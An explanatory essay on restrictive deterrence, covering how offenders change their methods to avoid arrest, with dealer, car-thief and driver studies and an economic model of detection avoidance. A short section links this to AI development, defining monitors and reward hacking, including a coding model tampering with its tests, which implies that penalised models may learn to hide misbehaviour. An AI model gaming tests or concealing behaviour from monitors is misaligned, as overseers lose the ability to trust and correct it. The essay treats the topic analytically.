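# Restrictive deterrence: when the threat of punishment changes how people offend instead of whether they do

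## What is restrictive deterrence?

In criminology, restrictive deterrence occurs when people who fear punishment keep offending but limit or alter what they do to lower the risk. They may offend less often, choose lesser offences, or take more care to avoid being seen. The American sociologist Jack Gibbs introduced the term in 1975 alongside absolute deterrence, in which the risk of punishment keeps a person from committing an offence at all. Researchers developed the idea mainly through studies of drug offenders and later extended it to car thieves, sex workers, sexual offenders and computer hackers, according to *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* (2021), a review of 34 studies.

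A threat of punishment that fails to stop someone from offending can still have a large effect on what that person does. The effect may be welcome, as when a burglar breaks into fewer houses, or unwelcome, as when the burglar breaks into just as many but leaves less evidence. Criminologists have called both effects "restrictive deterrence", which causes most of the problems with the term.

### The classical theory and perceived risk

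Deterrence theory goes back to the eighteenth-century writers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. Its central claim, as Mears and Stafford (2025) summarise it in *Getting Deterrence Right*, is that punishment deters more when it is more certain, more severe and swifter. In *Deterrence*, Nagin defines certainty as the probability of a legal sanction if someone commits the crime, severity as how onerous the consequences are if a sanction follows, and immediacy (which criminologists often call "celerity") as the time between the crime and its punishment.

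Most research examines one of these dimensions at a time, usually certainty. Mears and Stafford object that every real punishment has some degree of all three, and that they interact. If hardly any thieves go to prison, doubling the prison term may have almost no effect, while raising the chance of arrest could have a large one. Swiftness has received the least attention. It is hard to measure, and Nagin points out that its effect is ambiguous even in theory, because anyone gains by putting off a fine, but a person might reasonably want to get a prison term over with.

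Certainty is the product of several probabilities: arrest given the crime, prosecution given arrest, conviction given prosecution, and a sanction given conviction. Suppose the figures for some offence are 10%, 60%, 80% and 50%. The chance that one such offence ends in a sanction is then 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 2.4%. Doubling either the chance of arrest or the chance of a sanction after conviction would double that figure, but people may not respond equally to the two changes. Nagin concludes that almost all the evidence for the deterrent effect of certainty concerns the chance of arrest. In one randomised experiment he reviews, police roughly doubled patrols at places with a lot of crime, and total crime calls there fell by 6% to 13%. By contrast, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect. One likely reason is that an arrest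 damages a person's standing with family, friends and employers, whatever a court does later. Offenders also have more control over the chance of arrest than over the later probabilities, and much of restrictive deterrence consists of their attempts to reduce it.

People respond to their impressions of these quantities rather than to the actual values. A bicycle thief, for example, does not know what share of bicycle thefts leads to an arrest. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, notes in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) that offenders know little about the penalties for specific crimes, and that the sight of an officer with handcuffs is more likely to affect them than a new law. These impressions can be badly wrong. *Reassessing the Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (2022) compared the rankings of actual and perceived levels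 of certainty, severity and celerity, and found that they did not correspond, even after adjusting for one important source of error in measuring perceptions.

A change in the perceived risk of punishment doesn't guarantee a change in behavior either. Nagin describes a study by the economist Randi Hjalmarsson of young American men reaching the age at which adult courts handle their cases. Their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that their self-reported offending changed.

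People form these impressions partly from experience, and Mears and Stafford stress the experience of getting away with a crime, which earlier work had neglected. Offenders learn from their own escapes and from those of people they know. Avoiding punishment once can therefore also make it seem less likely the next time.

### Gibbs's distinction, in two wordings

*Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* quotes Gibbs's definitions from his 1975 book. Absolute deterrence describes a person who has "refrained throughout life" from a type of crime, at least partly because they believed it might bring punishment on someone. Restrictive deterrence is "the curtailment of a certain type of criminal activity" for a time, at least partly because the person believes this lowers the risk of punishment. Both definitions apply to one type of crime at a time, so fear of punishment might keep a man from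 robbery altogether but only make him careful about selling cannabis. Under both definitions, the person may be wrong about the risk and may have other motives.

Suppose Ned steals ten bicycles a month from the racks outside a railway station. His sister passes the same racks and has thought about taking a bicycle, but never does because she fears arrest. She is a case of absolute deterrence. Ned then hears that plain-clothes officers have started watching the station, and he cuts back to four bicycles a month to run the risk less often. This is restrictive deterrence by any definition.

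If Ned got scared and quit for good, the phrase "throughout life" would exclude him from absolute deterrence, because he has already stolen. Smith (2017), whose thesis *Who Are You?* is about people who break into computer systems, interprets the category more widely and includes offenders who desist completely after punishment. The wider reading is more practical because the narrower one would group a thief who gives up entirely with one who still steals every week.

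*The Paradoxical Impact of Criminal Sanctions* (Ekland-Olson, Lieb and Zurcher, 1984), a study of drug dealers in Texas, quotes a different definition by Gibbs and cites the same page number. It defines restrictive deterrence as "a reduction in the frequency of offenses". Tactics for evading detection, identification or arrest count only if they "have the effect of reducing the frequency of offenses". The two definitions agree on Ned's drop from ten bicycles to four but give different results in other cases.

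One difference is that "curtailment" is a looser term than "frequency". If Ned steals ten saddles a month instead of ten bicycles, he has curtailed his stealing in one sense, because he takes much less property, but he commits just as many offences.

The other difference is whether the offender means to offend less or simply ends up doing so. If Ned starts watching each rack for two evenings before he touches a lock, and this leaves him time for only four thefts a month, he qualifies under the frequency wording because his tactic reduced his thefts. He is harder to classify under the curtailment wording. He believes that watching the racks keeps him safe, not that stealing fewer bicycles does. The drop in thefts is a side effect of his caution, and he would steal the full ten if he could find the time. The Texas dealers were in much the same position. Their sales fell largely as a by-product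 of turning strangers away for fear of informants and undercover officers, which lost them contacts through whom they could have expanded.

The basic distinction has been useful in survey research because a single measure of "deterrence" would combine separate questions. Paternoster (1989), in *Absolute and Restrictive Deterrence in a Panel of Youth*, analysed data on four minor offences from 1,478 high school students. Perceived severity had no relation to either form of deterrence. Perceived certainty had some effect as an absolute deterrent, at least on whether students started offending. The perceived risk of sanctions was an important factor, though not the most important one, in how often they offended. However, a measure of frequency would miss the effect of the threat on a student who offended as often as before but hid it better.

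### Offending less and offending more skilfully

Bruce Jacobs, an American criminologist, extended the concept to include how offenders hide their crimes. For *Crack Dealers and Restrictive Deterrence* (1996), he interviewed 40 active street dealers in a midwestern city about how they tell a narcotics agent from a genuine buyer. He then divided restrictive deterrence into two types. Probabilistic restrictive deterrence means offending less often, as Gibbs had described. Particularistic restrictive deterrence means offending more skilfully, with measures fitted to the situation. For example, a dealer might pass the drug to a buyer during an elaborate street handshake.

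An offender might choose either because both can lower his risk of arrest. Suppose each of Ned's thefts carries the same independent chance *p* of arrest. Over *n* thefts, his chance of at least one arrest is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5% and he steals ten bicycles a month, that chance is about 40% a month. If he cuts back to four thefts, it falls to about 19%. If he keeps stealing ten but learns to be more discreet, lowering *p* to 2%, it falls to about 18%. The two changes reduce Ned's risk by nearly the same amount, but with the second he still steals six more bicycles a month from the station than with the first.

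Moeller, Copes and Hochstetler (2016), in *Advancing restrictive deterrence*, drew together 17 qualitative studies of drug dealing, prostitution and car theft, and arrived at a longer list. Offenders may reduce the frequency, severity or duration of their offending, or they may displace it in time, in place or in tactics. Displacement here means a shift of offending in response to enforcement, with no necessary change in the amount. Ned could do any of these things:

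| What changes | Ned's version | Does he commit fewer thefts? | Nearest type in Jacobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Goes out less and steals four bicycles a month | Yes | Probabilistic |
| Severity | Takes ten saddles and leaves the bicycles | No, but each theft is smaller | Particularistic |
| Duration | Steals from May to July, then stops until spring | Yes, over the year | Probabilistic |
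| Time | Moves from late evening to the morning rush | No | Particularistic |
| Place | Moves to a station without patrols | No | Particularistic |
| Tactics | Wears a high-visibility vest and looks like a workman clearing the racks | No | Particularistic |

Some strategies fit more than one row. Moving to the morning rush is a change of time, but it may also be a disguise, since a man with a bicycle attracts little notice at eight o'clock. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* instead sorts the strategies by purpose, using a scheme from Moeller and colleagues. Offenders use some strategies to lower the certainty of punishment, by avoiding arrest, and others to reduce its severity, by preparing for the possibility of arrest. Ned's vest serves the first purpose. Taking only saddles and keeping the stolen goods in a lock-up that nobody can trace to him serve the second. An advantage of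 this division is that it follows offenders' own reasoning, which appears often in the interview studies.

Displacement alone does not prove restrictive deterrence, because offenders also shift when something other than punishment gets in their way. From 1970, every new car sold in Britain had to have a steering column lock. New cars fell from 20.9% of all stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft stayed roughly constant because thieves turned to older cars without the lock. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* gives this as one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gain. The pattern looks just like Ned's move to another station, but the lock made new cars harder to steal without threatening thieves with punishment. Gibbs's definitions require that offenders change course because they perceive a risk of punishment,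 so a shift caused by a blocked opportunity does not qualify.

### If the amount of crime stays the same, has anything been deterred?

Ned in his vest is the difficult case. He still steals ten bicycles a month, as he did before the police began focusing on the station, but his risk of arrest has fallen by more than half.

Under the frequency wording, the threat of punishment has deterred nothing. This fits ordinary usage, in which deterring people means discouraging them from doing something, and Ned has not given anything up. Williams and Hawkins (1986), in *Perceptual Research on General Deterrence*, describe a similar conception of deterrence, using the example of a driver who refrains from speeding for fear of a fine. Counting any precaution as deterrence also risks making the word meaningless. Nearly every thief takes some precaution against arrest, so a threat would "deter" nearly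 everyone it failed to stop, and it would be hard to say what a failed threat looks like.

Moeller and colleagues take the broader view that research on restrictive deterrence should emphasise change in behaviour. This is reasonable because fear of arrest sent Ned out to buy the vest, just as it might have led him to steal less, and a theory of how threats work should cover both responses. Guan and Lo (2022), in *Proactive Criminal Thinking and Restrictive Deterrence*, describe this as adding the question of "how" people offend to the older question of "whether" they do. The frequency test also ignores real improvements. If Ned takes ten saddles instead of ten bicycles, the count of thefts is unchanged, but his victims are much better off.

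Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. A threat can deter many individual offences while the person commits as many as ever. Suppose Ned walks past an expensive bicycle because a police officer is standing next to it, then steals another one round the corner. The officer deterred the theft of the first bicycle, but Ned's monthly total did not change. Nagin makes the related point that arrests per reported crime don't measure the opportunities that offenders passed up because the risk looked too high. The Texas dealers thought about risk one deal at a time and had no clear view of their overall chance of arrest.

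Fear may also limit what individual offenders do without shrinking the whole market. Ekland-Olson and colleagues found that fear restricted how much each dealer sold, but they add in a footnote that cautious dealers left room for daring newcomers. The result may have been a larger number of smaller dealers, in which case enforcement did more to spread profits among dealers than to limit sales. They had no data to settle this. They also warn that they studied people who were still dealing, and that interviews with those who had quit might have shown that fear made them stop, as the classical theory predicts.

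Their work also complicates what "less involved in crime" means. Fear led the dealers to sell smaller amounts of drugs, but it apparently made them more committed to dealing and more attached to other dealers, since people who avoid strangers spend their time with the few associates they trust. Moeller and colleagues report a similar pattern in the studies they reviewed, where reductions in offending are partly offset as offenders become more embedded in criminal networks and grow bolder when their adaptations seem to work.

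Skill can also lengthen a criminal career. Guan and Lo cite earlier research in which offenders with a strategy went longer between arrests and were less willing to give up crime. If Ned steals four bicycles a month at a 5% risk of arrest per theft, he can expect an arrest about every five months, after 20 thefts. If he steals ten a month at a 2% risk, he can still expect an arrest about every five months, but after 50 thefts. Guan and Lo's own evidence is more limited. In a late-1970s survey of 850 male prisoners who had dealt drugs, they found that using crime strategies strengthened the link between the perceived rewards of crime and future offending only among experienced dealers. A sample of prisoners also leaves out the offenders whose strategies worked best.

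The broad meaning of restrictive deterrence seems worth keeping, if only to record that the threat had an effect, but it should not be treated as a measure of success. In the case of the vest, fear changed Ned's behaviour, but people at the station lose no fewer bicycles. A narrower term, detection avoidance, describes the vest exactly. It means effort to lower the chance of arrest, as opposed to offending less. Economists have a theory of when offenders will make this effort.

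### Terms from artificial intelligence

Developers of AI models face a related problem when they penalise misbehaviour that a detector flags. A detector, or monitor, is a system that scores a model's reasoning, outputs or internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each response it tries a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a flaw in how the developers measure success, without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might tamper with the tests meant to check its program. The chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer.

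## How do offenders change their methods when they fear arrest?

Most of what criminologists know about how offenders adapt comes from talking to them. The people in these studies sold drugs, stole cars or used their phones while driving. They took different precautions because they could get caught in different ways. A drug dealer might sell to someone working for the police, for example, while a car thief has to drive the stolen car on public roads. Some precautions reduce offending much more than others.

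### Dealers who stopped trusting strangers

Ekland-Olson and colleagues followed drug dealers in Texas for six years. They taped interviews with 19 and kept field notes on another 15 who refused to be taped. All were at least middlemen, who bought from producers or brokers and sold to other dealers. Marijuana was the main product, though several also sold cocaine, amphetamines or LSD.

Over the six years, the state expanded its force of full-time narcotics agents from about 25 to 112. Its spending on drug evidence and surveillance, mainly undercover purchases, was nearly $50,000 at the start and nearly $300,000 by the end. In 3,067 court cases that recorded how the arrest came about, informants had led to about 60% of the arrests and undercover purchases to another 20%, so a dealer's main danger was a customer or associate working with the police.

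At first the dealers, most of whom had university connections, were easy to reach. A former narcotics officer remembered houses where ten or twenty people lived and nobody knew anybody else. Officers made small purchases to build trust, then sought an introduction to someone more deeply involved. Once the dealers understood this tactic, they became wary of strangers. One described ordering an acquaintance out of his house for bringing a stranger along.

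The researchers called the result paradoxical because the same caution limited the dealers' trade and bound them more closely to it. It limited trade because frightened dealers avoided acquaintances, or what sociologists call weak ties, and a circle of close friends can buy only a limited amount. The most successful dealers used acquaintances to link circles that otherwise had no contact, like the man who knew everybody on campus when the outside dealers knew nobody there.

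Dealers became more committed to the trade because of the company they kept. Dealing already took up much of their time, and fear of arrest added planning and worry. They lost touch with people outside the trade and grew closer to a few other dealers. One man said that by his third season, twenty to forty of his contacts were in prison or facing charges, and the rest were drawing closer together. Avoiding acquaintances also made dealers less likely to hear about legitimate work good enough to tempt them away from dealing.

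Close ties could also reduce the harm from an arrest. After an arrest cost one dealer about $15,000, a friend supplied him with LSD on credit until he was back in business. Dealers who expected this kind of help had less to fear from the law. But an investigation could destroy the whole network. When a truck carrying several tons of marijuana overturned, the police inquiry put a Texas supplier out of business, along with at least two dealers who relied on him. Ekland-Olson and colleagues suggest that an arrest alone can do this kind of damage, which may explain why the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity.

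The study is more convincing about how caution limits sales than about how much. It gives no sales figures from before and after the growth in policing, and it has no comparison group of dealers in a place where policing stayed the same. The dealers also had other reasons to avoid strangers, since robbery and violence became more likely as their deals grew. The researchers concede that they could not separate these pressures from fear of the law. *Bentham's Sanction Typology and Restrictive Deterrence* (2014), a later study of 29 young, middle-class suburban sellers, addresses this problem by examining whether moral, sympathetic, religious and physical sanctions restrict sales in addition to legal ones.

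### Dealers who could not turn strangers away

The crack dealers Jacobs interviewed worked on the streets of a city of 390,000 people. They made money by selling very quickly to as many customers as possible, so they would have lost much of their trade if they had refused every stranger. Instead, they judged each buyer on the spot by looking for signs of deception in his appearance and listening for mistakes in how he asked for the drug. If they still had doubts, they sometimes tested him.

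In the companion article *Crack Dealers' Apprehension Avoidance Techniques*, Jacobs (1996) sorted dealers' other precautions into three groups: how they position themselves, where they keep their stock and how they manage the exchange. He objected that deterrence research had treated offenders as passive, as if they escaped punishment only because the police and courts were ineffective. If he is right, the arrest rate depends partly on offenders' own efforts, and it could fall because dealers have become better at avoiding arrest, even if the police are working as hard as ever.

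A dealer who screens buyers loses only a few doubtful customers, whereas the Texas dealers, who shut strangers out, lost access to whole circles of buyers. Undercover purchases by police may therefore reduce sales a lot in one market and very little in another. Jacobs's interviews can't show how well the screening worked, because a dealer rarely finds out whether a buyer he refused was an officer.

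*Defensive Strategies of the Street-Level Drug Trade* (Buerger, 1992) describes both approaches. Buerger observed police drug operations in Minneapolis over three years and spent a week with a street narcotics unit in Kansas City. Some outlets sold only to customers they knew. This gave the seller the lowest risk but greatly narrowed his market, as in Texas, and the police could still get in through informants. Other markets sold openly and in high volume. At one in Kansas City, officers counted between 50 and 75 people in the street and decided that undercover purchases would be futile and probably dangerous. The crowd protected each seller, because officers could not easily pick out the one who had sold to them, and it also helped the market sell more.

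The Kansas City officers thought their best option was to sweep the street from several directions at once, but they lacked the resources to try it. They wanted to push the dealers back into indoor selling, where the unit's normal tactics worked, so they would have counted a change of method as a success. Buerger saw these markets mostly from the police side and leaves open whether some of the arrangements were defences or just the habits of inexperienced sellers.

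### Car thieves who tried to look ordinary

A car thief risks arrest for as long as he keeps the car. *Drive it like you Stole it* (2006), based on interviews with 54 car thieves, reports that thieves manage this risk by creating an illusion of normality, making choices throughout the crime that let them pass as normal drivers in normal vehicles. This can therefore affect which car a thief takes as well as how he behaves in it.

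Unlike the Texas dealers' caution, this approach lets the offender keep what he wanted from the crime. Ned, the bicycle thief, does the same on a smaller scale by wearing a high-visibility vest. The owner of a stolen car still loses it, though the public may gain a little if the thief keeps to the speed limit to look normal.

Interviews with 35 active car thieves, published in 2014, found three broad responses to the threat of punishment: being selective about targets, trying to look normal, and being defiant. The interviewers argued that responding to a threat can make crime harder to detect and perhaps even increase it overall. This reverses a common assumption in deterrence research that threats most restrain the offenders who pay the most attention to risk.

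### Avoiding arrest and preparing for it

*Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* is the most systematic account of these methods. It reviews 34 studies dating from 1984 to 2019, 22 of which rely on interviews alone. The review describes offenders as responding to risk rather than seeking it out.

Offenders who fear arrest may blend into everyday life, choose safer times and places, or watch for undercover officers. How they blend in depends on who they are. Several studies found that women who sold drugs took advantage of people's expectations of women, such as the assumption that a mother with her children is not there to deal. These women had generally not copied male dealers' methods.

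Offenders try to reduce the penalty they would face if caught by choosing a less serious offence, handing the riskiest work to others, keeping most of their stock elsewhere or cooperating with the police. These methods affect other people very differently. A dealer who switches from crack to cannabis because the sentence is lighter does less harm, but one who hires a runner to carry the drugs sells as much as before and shifts the risk of punishment onto someone with less money and power.

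The law can encourage this kind of adjustment. Buerger notes that many American states make possession charges more serious for larger quantities and treat a large amount as evidence of intent to sell. Street sellers therefore carried small amounts and went back for more. This reduced how much a seller had on him at any one time, but not necessarily how much he sold in a day.

The two kinds of method also interact. The review suggests that sellers who face a lighter penalty take less trouble to avoid attention, so a marijuana seller worries less than a heroin dealer about when and where to sell. If so, offenders who manage to reduce the penalty they face would also become easier to catch. The review offers this as an illustration and cites no study that measured it. It also found little research on what offenders do between arrest and sentence, when a guilty plea or cooperation could still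 change the outcome.

Almost all this evidence comes from Western countries, but newer research in China has found similar methods. Guo and Kong (2023), in *I Sometimes Pretended to Get Groceries*, interviewed 24 people in prison for drug offences. The prisoners' most common strategies were filtering out risky people, keeping others less informed than themselves, and knowing when to stop. Knowing when to stop differs from a disguise because it may involve real restraint.

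### Who weighs the risk?

All these methods require an offender to think about arrest. Jacobs introduced the word "deterrability" for an offender's capacity or willingness to calculate risk. Deterrable people may still offend. Ned is deterrable because he pays attention to patrols and adjusts to them, but he still steals. His cousin once took a bicycle in a rage and threw it in the river without considering whether anyone was watching, so he was not deterrable at that moment.

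Jacobs and Cherbonneau (2019), in *Reconciling Emotion and Rational Choice*, describe thefts much like the cousin's. They interviewed 35 active car thieves in a large Midwestern city about what they call negativistic offending, which is malicious, spiteful or destructive. The consequences of such thefts seem irrelevant to the thief, so the threat of punishment should produce neither restraint nor concealment.

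How easily offenders are deterred depends on their circumstances as well as their temperament, and *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* gives several examples. Drug offenders with a marriage or a job have more to lose and are more likely to reconsider. When he started dealing, a former college football player in the Texas study worried less about jail than about what an arrest would do to his friendships outside the drug scene. Offenders with partners in crime are less likely to reconsider, because partners spread the blame and make the group feel in control. A run of escapes can make an offender bolder, and an arrest can also lower his estimate of the risk if he reasons that another is unlikely to follow so soon.

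The people who respond most to threats may also be the best at avoiding detection. The review found that fear of arrest restrained some offenders and prompted others to invent new methods, but it could not establish which kinds of perceived risk have which effect. This is a serious gap because police who make arrest seem more likely would want to know whether this will lead to fewer offences or better planned ones.

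Offenders may also take precautions without feeling much fear. In *I straight up criminalized myself on messenger*, van der Sanden, Wilkins and Rychert (2023) interviewed 33 people in New Zealand who bought or sold drugs through social media and messaging apps. Most were not very worried about the police, yet almost all took some precaution, such as using code words or messages that delete themselves. The researchers attribute this partly to online privacy habits that people also use to keep information from parents and employers. If so, people would take some of these precautions even without the threat of punishment. The precautions may also have made people feel safe. The interviews were held at one point in time, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

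A method can also become popular because it feels safe, even if it doesn't reduce the risk of arrest. Van der Sanden and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who traded drugs through apps were often wrong about which services encrypted their messages.

### How offenders learn

Offenders learn partly by doing. Many in the reviewed studies did not notice they were learning and called their skill instinct. According to the review, a dealer who "just knows" when someone is an undercover officer has usually spent a long time watching the street. Even an arrest or a prison term can teach him something about what went wrong.

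Offenders, especially beginners, seem to learn more from other people's experience than from their own. Dealers watch one another work, and they gossip about police routines and about anyone who has recently had contact with officers or behaved oddly. They pick up methods faster this way than by trial and error, and they drop some that don't work. In a study by Anwar and Loughran that the review cites, serious juvenile offenders gave nearly eight times as much weight to other signals, including their peers' experience, as to their own arrest record.

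Dealers are selective about which rumours they believe. Studies in the review found that they commonly avoided anyone rumoured to be an informant, at least for a while, but did not drop a recent associate arrested only for a traffic matter. They took gossip more seriously when they were close to the person telling it, and less seriously when they were close to the person it was about. An informant with loyal friends might therefore go undetected for longer.

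Gossip spreads through connections, which may be another side of the Texas paradox. Dealers lost sales by keeping to closed circles, but those circles were also full of people who knew one another and had survived several years of undercover policing. If knowledge of how to avoid arrest spreads through close ties, enforcement that drives dealers together may also help them learn faster. The reviewers say that researchers have not yet established which kinds of ties spread these skills best.

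People can also learn, without acquiring any skill, that they are unlikely to be punished. In Bates and Anderson's *Young Drivers, Deterrence Theory, and Punishment Avoidance*, some young drivers took deliberate steps to avoid the police. Others had talked their way out of a ticket or knew someone who had, and some had parents who paid the fine. A driver whose parents pay still learns that he faces little punishment for offending.

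### Drivers who pause and drivers who hide

Navigation apps now give drivers some of the information that dealers get from gossip. Truelove, Nicolls and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025), in *I probably feel slightly more invincible*, spoke to 58 drivers in Queensland, Australia, who used technology that shows the location of speed cameras or police. Most used it mainly to find their way. Some said the warnings helped them obey the law because they checked their speed more often and noticed when they had drifted over the limit.

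Drivers who broke the rules on purpose used the same warnings differently. Those who sped or used a phone would stop as they approached a camera, and most expected to start again after passing it, so a visible camera prevents these offences only along a short stretch of road. Drunk drivers cannot pause their offence and can only avoid the checkpoint. Participants said that such drivers would take another route, or plan one before setting out. How offenders adapt therefore depends partly on whether they can stop and restart the offence.

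Some of the drivers who broke rules also said they would be more likely to use the technology to avoid detection if the penalty were high. Others said they would use it whatever the penalty, because they did not want any fine. The drivers were predicting their own behavior, and everyone in the sample already used the apps.

Several police officers in the same state described a similar reaction to a real increase in penalties, saying that drivers now held their phones lower, out of sight. In February 2020, Queensland had raised the fine for using a phone while driving from A$400 to A$1,000, and the demerit points, which count towards losing a licence, from three to four. Truelove, Mills and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 26 officers in 2021 and 2022 for *The missing piece in deterring phone use while driving* (2026). Some had seen a clear drop in phone use that faded once the advertising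 stopped, after three to six months by one estimate, and others had seen no change.

One officer had issued about one phone ticket a month before the fine increased and none in the year after. He thought drivers had become better at hiding their phones. But he would also have issued no tickets if most drivers near him had stopped using their phones while driving, and an officer on the road cannot easily tell which has happened. The interviews are good evidence that some drivers hide their phones, because officers had caught people doing it. Whether the higher fine caused more hiding is less certain, since drivers were already concealing phones before 2020 and the state also changed its legal definition of phone use in 2021, so the interviews are only weak evidence for that.

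### The people missing from the interviews

The main weakness of this research is that its samples exclude people who gave up offending, because Jacobs and the car theft researchers recruited active offenders. Ekland-Olson and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own sample. Their middlemen were still dealing, and had started on a smaller scale and become more deeply involved despite the risk. The sample therefore missed anyone whom fear had stopped, either before or after they became middlemen.

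Suppose 100 people steal bicycles from Ned's station when the plain-clothes patrols begin. Either 60 of them give up and 40 carry on more carefully, or all 100 carry on more carefully. In both cases, a researcher who interviews 20 active thieves will hear about careful stealing from all 20. Their accounts would be accurate, but the researcher couldn't tell from them whether the patrols had stopped most of the thieves or none of them.

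Offenders who have avoided arrest for a long time may also misjudge why. Suppose 64 dealers take useless precautions, and police arrest half of those still free each year. After three years, eight will still be free by luck alone. Each could honestly describe his precautions and conclude that they had worked. Prison samples like Guo and Kong's have the opposite problem, since they leave out anyone who was never caught.

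The finding that offenders adapt still holds. Dealers, thieves and drivers in several countries take the same kinds of precaution, and officers who try to catch them describe much the same behaviour. The interviews also explain why a precaution might reduce offending in one market but not in another, which a crime rate cannot do. But *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* could not establish which strategies work best for which offences, because so few of its studies were quantitative. Interviews with active offenders also cannot show what share of offenders stopped. To measure that, researchers need to choose their sample before the threat changes and follow everyone in it, including the people who quit.

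## Why can harsher punishment lead to more concealment?

Interviews show how offenders try to avoid arrest, but not how much harder they try when penalties rise. Economists have studied this with a model in which an offender weighs the effort and expense of each precaution against the punishment it might save him. In the simplest version, a higher penalty reduces crime but makes the remaining offenders hide more. Under some further conditions, a higher penalty can also increase crime.

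The American economist Gary Becker set out the modern theory in 1968. A potential offender compares what he would gain from a crime with the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. If a thief is risk-neutral, meaning he cares only about the average outcome, a 50% chance of a £100 fine deters him as much as a 5% chance of a £1,000 fine, because both cost him £50 on average. The second is much cheaper for the public, because a fine only moves money from one person to another, whereas catching thieves takes up police and court time. Becker concluded that the state should catch few offenders and fine them heavily.

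This advice assumes that the state alone decides how likely detection is. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) instead modeled offenders who can pay to reduce their chance of being caught. Sanchirico (2006) illustrates the consequence in *Detection Avoidance*. If the fine is $100,000, cutting the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to the offender. If the fine doubles, the same cut is worth $2,000, so a precaution that achieves it for $1,500 becomes worth buying only after the increase.

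Malik concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best, because what offenders spend on avoiding punishment is a real cost. Beccaria had raised the basic idea in the eighteenth century, warning that savage punishments drive people to greater lengths to escape them, including further crimes.

### The offender's calculation

Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, give a convenient statement of the model. Each person has one opportunity to offend, which would bring a benefit *b*. He can spend an amount *x* on detection avoidance. His chance of detection, *p*(*x*), falls as he spends more, but each extra pound buys a smaller reduction than the last. If the police catch him, he pays a penalty *s*. The expected cost of offending is

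*C* = *p*(*x*)*s* + *x*

The first term is the expected penalty and the second is what he spends on hiding. He chooses the *x* that makes *C* as small as possible, then offends if *b* is greater than *C*. To minimise *C*, he keeps spending until an extra pound saves him exactly a pound in expected punishment, which happens when −*p*′(*x*)*s* = 1. A larger *s* makes every reduction in *p* more valuable, so he spends more before he stops.

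Suppose that *p*(*x*) = 0.5 · exp(−0.1*x*). An offender who takes no precautions has a 50% chance of detection. Spending £10 on precautions lowers it to about 18%, and £20 lowers it to about 7%. Suppose also that people's benefits from the offence are spread evenly between £0 and £100, so that if offending costs £30 in total, 70% of people offend. The table shows the results for three penalties.

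| Penalty | Spent on hiding, per offender | Chance of detection | Total expected cost | Share of people who offend | Detected offenders, as a share of all people | Share who would offend if hiding were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £0 | 50% | £10 | 90% | 45% | 90% |
| £100 | £16.10 | 10% | £26.10 | 74% | 7.4% | 50% |
| £400 | £30.00 | 2.5% | £40.00 | 60% | 1.5% | 0% |

Raising the penalty from £20 to £400 leads 30 people in every 100 to give up the offence. This is absolute deterrence in the wider sense that includes people who quit. The other 60 offenders carry on and hide what they do.

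Hiding makes the penalty much less effective. If nobody could hide, a £200 penalty would end the offence, because the expected penalty would be £100 and nobody gains more than that from the offence. With hiding, each doubling of the penalty adds only about £7 to the total cost of offending, and it would take a penalty of about £162,000 to stop everyone.

That last figure depends on the unrealistic assumption that offenders can always buy another precaution that works. Suppose instead that no amount of spending can push the chance of detection below 5%. Once offenders reach that limit, a higher penalty no longer leads them to hide more, and the expected penalty starts to rise again. A penalty of about £1,540 would then be enough to end the offence. Harsher penalties are therefore most likely to lose their deterrent effect where offenders have plenty of precautions left to try.

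Every offender in the example hides to the same extent, because the best *x* depends on the penalty and not on the offender's gain. Real offenders differ more in how much they hide. *Too much or not enough crimes?* (Langlais, 2007) models offenders who can conceal their illegal gains and so keep them after an arrest. In this model, some people obey the law, some offend and conceal their gains, and others offend without concealing them.

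### Severity reduces certainty

From the first row of the table to the last, the penalty rises twentyfold and the chance of detection falls to one-twentieth of its original level, so the expected penalty is £10 in all three rows. Economists usually treat the certainty and severity of punishment as things the state can adjust separately, but here offenders respond to greater severity by making detection less likely.

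Whatever the offender has already spent on hiding, an extra pound removes about a tenth of the remaining expected penalty. This saves him more than £1 as long as the expected penalty is above £10, so he keeps spending until it falls to £10. A harsher penalty increases how much he has to spend to reach £10 but doesn't change that stopping point.

All the extra deterrence in the table therefore comes from the cost of hiding. Sanchirico points out that a dollar spent on avoiding punishment deters an offender about as much as a dollar of punishment, since both are costs of the offence. At a penalty of £400, £30 of the £40 cost that deters people is spent on hiding.

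Suppose the police make hiding half as effective, so that each extra pound spent on it removes only a twentieth of the expected penalty (0.05 in the formula instead of 0.1). Offenders now stop spending on hiding once the expected penalty has fallen to £20. At a penalty of £100, the total cost of offending rises from £26.10 to £38.30, and the share of people who offend falls from 74% to 62%. To get the same reduction by raising the penalty alone, the state would have to increase it to about £340.

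Each remaining offender also spends slightly more on hiding, £18.30 instead of £16.10. Sanchirico warns that this can happen, because people may try harder when a task becomes harder. Total spending still falls a little here, from about £1,190 to £1,130 per 100 people in the population, because there are fewer offenders.

Extra hiding offsets very little of each small increase in the penalty. Suppose an offender faces a £100 penalty and, with his current precautions, a 10% chance of detection. If the penalty rises to £101 and he changes nothing, his expected penalty rises by 10p. Adjusting his precautions saves him only a small fraction of a penny, because he had already chosen the level at which a little more or less hiding makes almost no difference to him. Economists call this result the envelope theorem. The increase therefore deters him almost as much as it would if he could not adjust.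 But because of the precautions he had already taken, it deters him much less than it would deter someone who had never hidden, whose expected penalty would rise by 50p.

Researchers have found stronger evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. One reason may be that longer sentences give offenders a reason to lower their chance of serving one. Another likely reason is that real offenders often don't know the penalties, whereas everyone in the model knows both the penalty and how well each precaution works.

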